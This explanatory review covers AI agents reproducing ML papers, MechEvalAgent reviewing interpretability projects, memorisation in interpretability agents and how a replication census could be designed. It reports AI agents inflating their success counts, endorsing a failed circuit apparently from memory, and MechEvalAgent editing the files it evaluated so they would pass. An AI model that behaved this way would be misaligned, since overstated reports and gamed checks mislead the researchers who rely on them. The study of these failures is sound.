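Only the last row tests replication, the check that can catch errors in the original code, and the agents did worst on it. Salunkhe and colleagues mention that a human researcher had earlier replicated 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, though the papers and criteria were different.

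The best agents available would probably do better than those in the table. Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. They also note that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents only have to rerun working code.

Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU allowance on average, so computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Another 76 attempts followed the method and still missed the target. Nobody reproduced those papers by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or the paper, which makes an agent's failure weak evidence against a published result.

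The agents' own success counts were unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditing model confirmed only 10 of its runs, so at least 33 of its claims were wrong or unsupported. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 successes, but the auditing model confirmed 27 of its runs.

### Agents as reviewers of interpretability research

Success is easy to define when the target is a number like 79.42%. Interpretability papers also claim that a circuit works in a certain way, and a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports that claim. *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents built to make this judgment and released in February 2026.

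MechEvalAgent receives a project's plan, code, data, final report and a guide to the code. One agent reruns the experiments without access to the report, so that it can't copy the results, and another compares the new findings with the report's. Others check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. Each agent answers a list of yes-or-no questions.

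The researchers evaluated 30 projects: ten in which AI agents had replicated a published study, ten in which AI agents had explored an open question, and ten written by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the evidence.

The 90% figure includes minor faults, so it is not the share of projects with wrong results. A project failed a check if any one of three runs of MechEvalAgent flagged a problem, and one of the reproducibility checks fails code for being repetitive. Many other failures came from missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which the agents doing the research often fixed a few lines later. Some faults were serious, though. For example, one human-written project reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but its repository contained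 no code for them.

The circuit with a performance of −4.2% came from an agent that was replicating a well-known study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The agent ran the proposed circuit alone and computed

performance = 100% × (average gap with the circuit alone) / (average gap in the full model)

where the gap is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. A circuit that does the whole job gets about 100%, and one that does nothing gets 0%. At −4.2% the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent still endorsed it. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In a project on unanswerable questions, an agent defended a circuit even though disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

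MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 more that they had missed. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on the AI-generated projects and about an hour on the human-written ones. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% in versions that couldn't run the code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, so the 51 extra problems still need an outside check.

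The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one report, a figure presented as a neuron's effect on a whole set of tasks came from the translation task alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access to them.

### Remembering a circuit instead of finding it

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent on six published circuits and found that comparing its answers with the published ones can be misleading.

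Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 example prompts and a list of the attention heads and MLPs in a circuit. It studies each component separately. In each round it proposes three to five hypotheses, then chooses experiments that use the logit lens, activation patching or attention patterns. It decides when to stop, then describes what the component does. Claude then groups components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matches each description to one in the original paper.

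The agent's answers looked competitive with the human ones, but so did the answers from a simpler system in which Claude saw one fixed batch of results and ran no experiments. Some circuits also have very few roles to choose from. The "greater-than" circuit has two, so a judge that matched descriptions at random would be right about half the time.

The published answers aren't always right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

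Memorisation is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the two-names circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its score was well short of perfect. Claude showed no direct recall of other circuits but could often guess a plausible mechanism.

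To see how much Claude relied on the evidence, they mixed the experimental results with a scrambled copy:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

If Claude had ignored the results, scrambling them would have made no difference. Claude's accuracy changed little at low values of α but fell clearly above 0.7, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. At low values, Claude may have relied on memory, or enough of the real pattern may have survived the noise.

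Shuffling the order of the heads within each layer would be another control that takes little compute. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so their order doesn't affect the model, but an agent that remembers what "head 9 in layer 9" does would describe the wrong head. Shuffling wouldn't stop an agent from guessing roles that are common in such circuits.

### A test without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use the published explanations at all. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). They exchange each set separately and compute

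distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then score a grouping by whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. For a head with average distance a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, the standard score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1. The table shows averages over all heads, and over repeated runs for the two AI systems.

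| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Two names, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which is some evidence that the measure picks up real differences in function. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to match the published ones better. The exception was in Pythia 160M, the model with the doubtful "previous-token" label, so errors in the published groups may partly explain it.

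Even the published groups score at most 0.21, and the test doesn't measure whether a description is right. A system would lose no points if it grouped the heads correctly but mislabelled every group, or if it had memorized the groups from the paper. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look alike, whatever each does. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

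### Cheaper to run than to check

Attempts in the RECLAIM study cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. At that cost, a large group of volunteers can try to reproduce a whole conference's papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) asked volunteers with coding agents to test the major claims of every paper at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and to record their work in public logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

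An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of those papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers instructed the judge not to rely on the agents' own assessments and rechecked every claimed falsification themselves. False confirmations are harder to catch because people have little reason to dispute them.

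People can't read all of this closely. At the 2.2 hours that MechEvalAgent's human experts needed per project, checking each logbook once would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Economists face a similar backlog. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 published sets of data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter.

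An agent can save a small interpretability team time by installing the software and rerunning the original code. The team can then spend its hours on controls and on cases where rival explanations predict different results. An agent working alone may stop at the first plausible number, whereas the beginner who tested the J-lens on GPT-2 questioned even the result that favoured the lens.

Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. If ten agents run on the same model and that model has memorized the paper, they may all report the published circuit without having found it themselves.

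## How often prominent findings have held up

Nobody seems to have published a study that picks interpretability claims from the literature by a fixed rule, retests each one and counts how many hold, so the field's replication rate is unknown. The available evidence consists of small audits of what papers report, some figures for machine learning as a whole, and retests of well-known claims.

### What researchers have counted

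Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, come closest to a census. They examined the assumptions behind the causal claims in ten well-known papers, including Anthropic's first SAE study. Causal claims from patching, for instance, depend on the patch not activating a parallel route that is normally idle. None of the ten papers had a section setting out such assumptions, and none included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three included a partial check.

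Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section of the main text, so this second result adds almost no evidence. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers by hand, and they say the results don't estimate how common the problem is. Their audit checks whether papers state their assumptions, and a paper that doesn't can still be right.

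*The Story is Not the Science* checked whether projects had error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests on their main results. Six of the ten human-written projects passed, and none of the 20 agent-run projects did. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the true share of human-written projects that pass could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers release working code or repeat their analysis with a second random seed.

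To see whether an SAE feature matters, researchers often switch it off and measure how much the model's predictions change. The feature may be active on a hundred tokens, and they usually measure at the one where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) checked five papers and found that none reported the token position used for this measurement.

The SAE determines the token at which a feature's effect is measured. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, changing one training choice each time. Any two of them gave the same token for only 13.9% of features, compared with 3.5% by chance. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, the apparent differences between them on individual features fell from 7.6% of the variance to about zero. Two teams could therefore report different effects for the same feature just because they measured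 at different tokens.

Figures for machine learning as a whole are a rough guide, but they also depend on the counting method. *Position* (2026), a position paper on verifiability, searched the full text of conference papers for links to code and found them in around half. It cites another study that found public code for only 20% of papers at three large conferences in 2024. Public code may also not work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, one of the seven circuit-finding objectives documented in a public library failed to run on the library's own standard task.

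*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reproduced six of seven studies that shared both code and data. With so few studies, the 95% interval runs from 42% to nearly 100%. Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports successful reproductions of 162 out of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, all attempted without the original code. The papers were not a random sample, and most predate current language models.

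### Twelve claims and their outcomes

The table sorts twelve prominent claims into four categories. "Reproduced" means researchers replicated the main result and found no strong reason to change the explanation. "Changed explanation" means researchers replicated the result, but a different explanation now fits it at least as well. "Some conditions" means the result held only for certain models, methods, topics or settings. "Not recovered" means nobody replicated the result.

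| Claim | Original model | Retested by | Independent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps show which pixels mattered | Image classifiers | Adebayo and colleagues | Mostly | Some conditions |
| A probe can find what a model takes to be true without labelled answers | Several language models | Farquhar and colleagues; Levinstein and Herrmann | Yes | Some conditions |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | GPT-2 XL | Hase and colleagues | Yes | Changed explanation |
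| Networks learn group multiplication by multiplying matrices | Small purpose-built networks | Stander and colleagues; Wilson Wu and colleagues | Yes | Changed explanation |
| A few attention heads largely decide between a stored fact and contradicting text | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B | Dotsinski and colleagues | Yes | Some conditions |
| SAEs find interpretable features | Anthropic's one-layer transformer | Nanda | Yes | Reproduced |
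| Steering with an SAE feature has the effect its label suggests | Claude 3 Sonnet | Ronge and colleagues; Arad and colleagues | Yes | Some conditions |
| A model finds "Texas" on the way to "Austin" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Hanna and colleagues | No | Reproduced |
| A model plans its rhyme at the line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Jacopin; Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues | Mixed | Some conditions |
| A model can notice an injected concept | Claude Opus 4.1 | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues; Lederman and Mahowald; others | Mostly | Changed explanation |
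| The J-lens reads intermediate steps that the model uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nanda's team; *JLence*; others | Yes | Some conditions |
| Emotion directions influence preferences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hollowell; Hong | Yes | Some conditions |

Two claims were reproduced, three held up but with a different explanation, seven held only under some conditions, and none failed entirely. Only one of the two reproductions was independent, because the "Texas" retest shares authors with the original.

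The table's count of zero failures depends on how finely one divides the claims. Counting Jacopin's three parts of the rhyme-planning claim separately would add two failures.

Other rows are also debatable. The fact-versus-text result could count as a changed explanation, because some of its prompts contained the answer. The first SAE features could too, if you give weight to the later studies of random networks and different seeds. The introspection row is the least settled, because researchers still disagree about what produces the "yes".

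### Three meanings of "replicated"

Counting replications separately for each kind of claim changes the totals more. The measurement and mechanism counts cover only the first five rows, whose models outsiders can inspect or retrain. The generalisation counts cover the other seven rows, whose findings began in unreleased Anthropic models, as well as the fact-versus-text claim, which the Amsterdam team also tested on Llama.

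| What counts as replicated | Claims tested | Claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: the main effect came back in the original kind of model | 5 | 5 |
| Mechanism: the original explanation largely survived further tests | 5 | 1 |
| Generalisation, loosely: the effect appeared in at least one other model | 8 | 8 |
| Generalisation, strictly: it appeared in most of the models and settings tried | 8 | 3 |

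The fact-versus-text account is the only mechanism that passed, since the heads do suppress copying as proposed. Some but not all saliency methods also passed. The three claims that generalised under the strict rule are interpretable SAE features, the "Texas" step and the detection of injections. The "Texas" step passed in tests with transcoders, but J-lens swaps of intermediate steps in small models mostly failed.

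The share of findings in this table that held up ranges from one in five to eight in eight depending on the type of claim, so selective quoting could support either a sceptical or an enthusiastic view. The low score for mechanisms makes sense because a single run can confirm a measurement, while an explanation has to hold up against every alternative that anyone thinks to test.

### Why the table doesn't give a rate

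The table includes only well-known claims that someone has retested. Surprising claims, such as the claim that a model can detect changes to its own activations, attract more tests than routine ones. Seven of the twelve claims come from Anthropic, so the table describes that company's most prominent results better than it describes the field. Even in a random sample, two reproduced claims out of twelve would be compatible with a true reproduction rate between 2% and 48%.

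Publication adds another bias. Let r be the true share of claims that hold, c the chance that someone publishes a confirmation and f the chance that someone publishes a failure. Among published retests, the share of confirmations is

rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Published retests could overstate or understate the share of claims that hold, because researchers don't publish every result. Suppose 70% of claims hold. If researchers publish 40% of failures but only 10% of confirmations, because confirmations seem dull, 37% of published retests will be positive. If they publish 20% of confirmations but only 10% of failures, because they suspect a bug in their own code when a retest fails and give up, the figure will be 82%. Both habits are plausible in interpretability, and nobody knows which is stronger.

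Many retests are also hard to find. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for general readers, reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. *JLence* exists only as a code repository. A comment under *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* compares the J-lens with counting words. Noël mentions that a reimplementation of another team's detector yielded less than half the prevalence the team had reported, but only in a paragraph on related work. A title search for "replication" would miss all four but find *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*.

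Most claims have probably never been retested. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a database of 13,000 studies on how AI models work. Even if each study made only one claim, twelve claims would be less than 0.1% of the total. Their AI system reproduced 16 papers, but they scored how reliably it carried out the experiments, not how many of the papers' claims were right.

### How psychologists obtained a rate

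A defensible replication rate starts with a defined population of studies, as *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) shows. The collaboration drew a quasi-random sample from the 2008 articles of three important psychology journals, according to *Good science is reproducible science*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the paper. It matched the studies with teams that had relevant expertise, which improved the replications but made the sample less random. Studies that no team wanted, perhaps because they needed rare equipment, could drop out.

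The teams then repeated 100 studies, using samples large enough for high statistical power and the original materials where they could get them. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The replicated effects were on average half the original size.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration also reported other measures of success. The original effect size fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases, and the replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. When the original and new data were combined, 68% of the effects were significant, but that figure assumes that the original results were unbiased. The success rate for the same 100 studies therefore ranges from 36% to 68%, depending on the measure. The strength of the original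 evidence predicted success better than the characteristics of either team did.

*The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) argues that nobody can call a replication rate a crisis without saying what rate to expect. This is right, because even if every original finding were true, replications with 80% power would miss a fifth of them. The paper also objects that the 36% pools different effect sizes and conditions, so it has no stable meaning however precise it is. That is a good reason not to treat 36% as the probability that any particular finding is true. But the figure still describes how studies from those journals fared under one protocol, and interpretability has no comparable figure.

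### What an interpretability census would need

A census should begin with a list of eligible studies, such as everything published in 2025 at the main machine-learning conferences and interpretability workshops. The list should also include studies from laboratories' own sites and widely read forum posts. The database behind *Mechanist* could help build it, after someone removes duplicates and papers without a testable claim. A fixed rule, such as "the first causal claim in the abstract", would then select one claim from each sampled paper, so that replicators can't choose the easiest or most doubtful one.

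Closed-model studies are likely to be a minority, so the census would have to sample them more heavily to say anything about them. It would then have to weight the results:

overall rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

where N_h is the number of eligible claims in group h, N is the total and p_h is the share that held in that group's sample. Suppose there are 900 claims about open models and 100 about closed ones, and the census tests 50 of each. If 30 of the open-model claims and 15 of the closed-model ones hold, the raw share is 45%, but the weighted rate is 57%. For closed models the rate would cover only generalisation, unless the laboratories agreed to run outsiders' code and publish every result.

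The number of claims needed for a margin of error d is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If half of claims hold up, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes a sample of 96 claims, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 384. Each group of 50 claims would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margins would be somewhat wider, because claims that rely on the same library or SAE could fail together.

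Teams should draw their claims by lottery and set the pass marks before they start. An easy way to do the latter is to publish a timestamped analysis plan before the main run, as *Explanation Multiplicity* did. That paper's conclusions about circuits often changed with reasonable choices of method, so each team should run several analyses with different reasonable methods and report how many support the claim. Measurement, mechanism and generalisation need separate verdicts and effect sizes. The census should also publish the number of abandoned attempts and the reasons for them.

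Standard tests would make the results easier to compare. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide four tasks with fixed pairs of inputs for patching, and keep some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. They found that SAE features were no better than plain neurons at locating the variables a model uses. Anyone running a census also has to check that a model can do a task before testing how it does it, because GPT-2 small scored 0.92 on the two-names task but no more than 0.09 on any of the others.

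Computing for 100 claims would cost a manageable $29,000 or so, based on the Amsterdam rerun's cost of about $290 per claim. People's time would cost more. In *The Story is Not the Science*, human experts with access to the original code needed an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written project. At that rate, 100 projects would take 335 hours. Replications with new code would take longer, and someone would also have to devise a rival explanation for each of the claims that matter most for mechanism.
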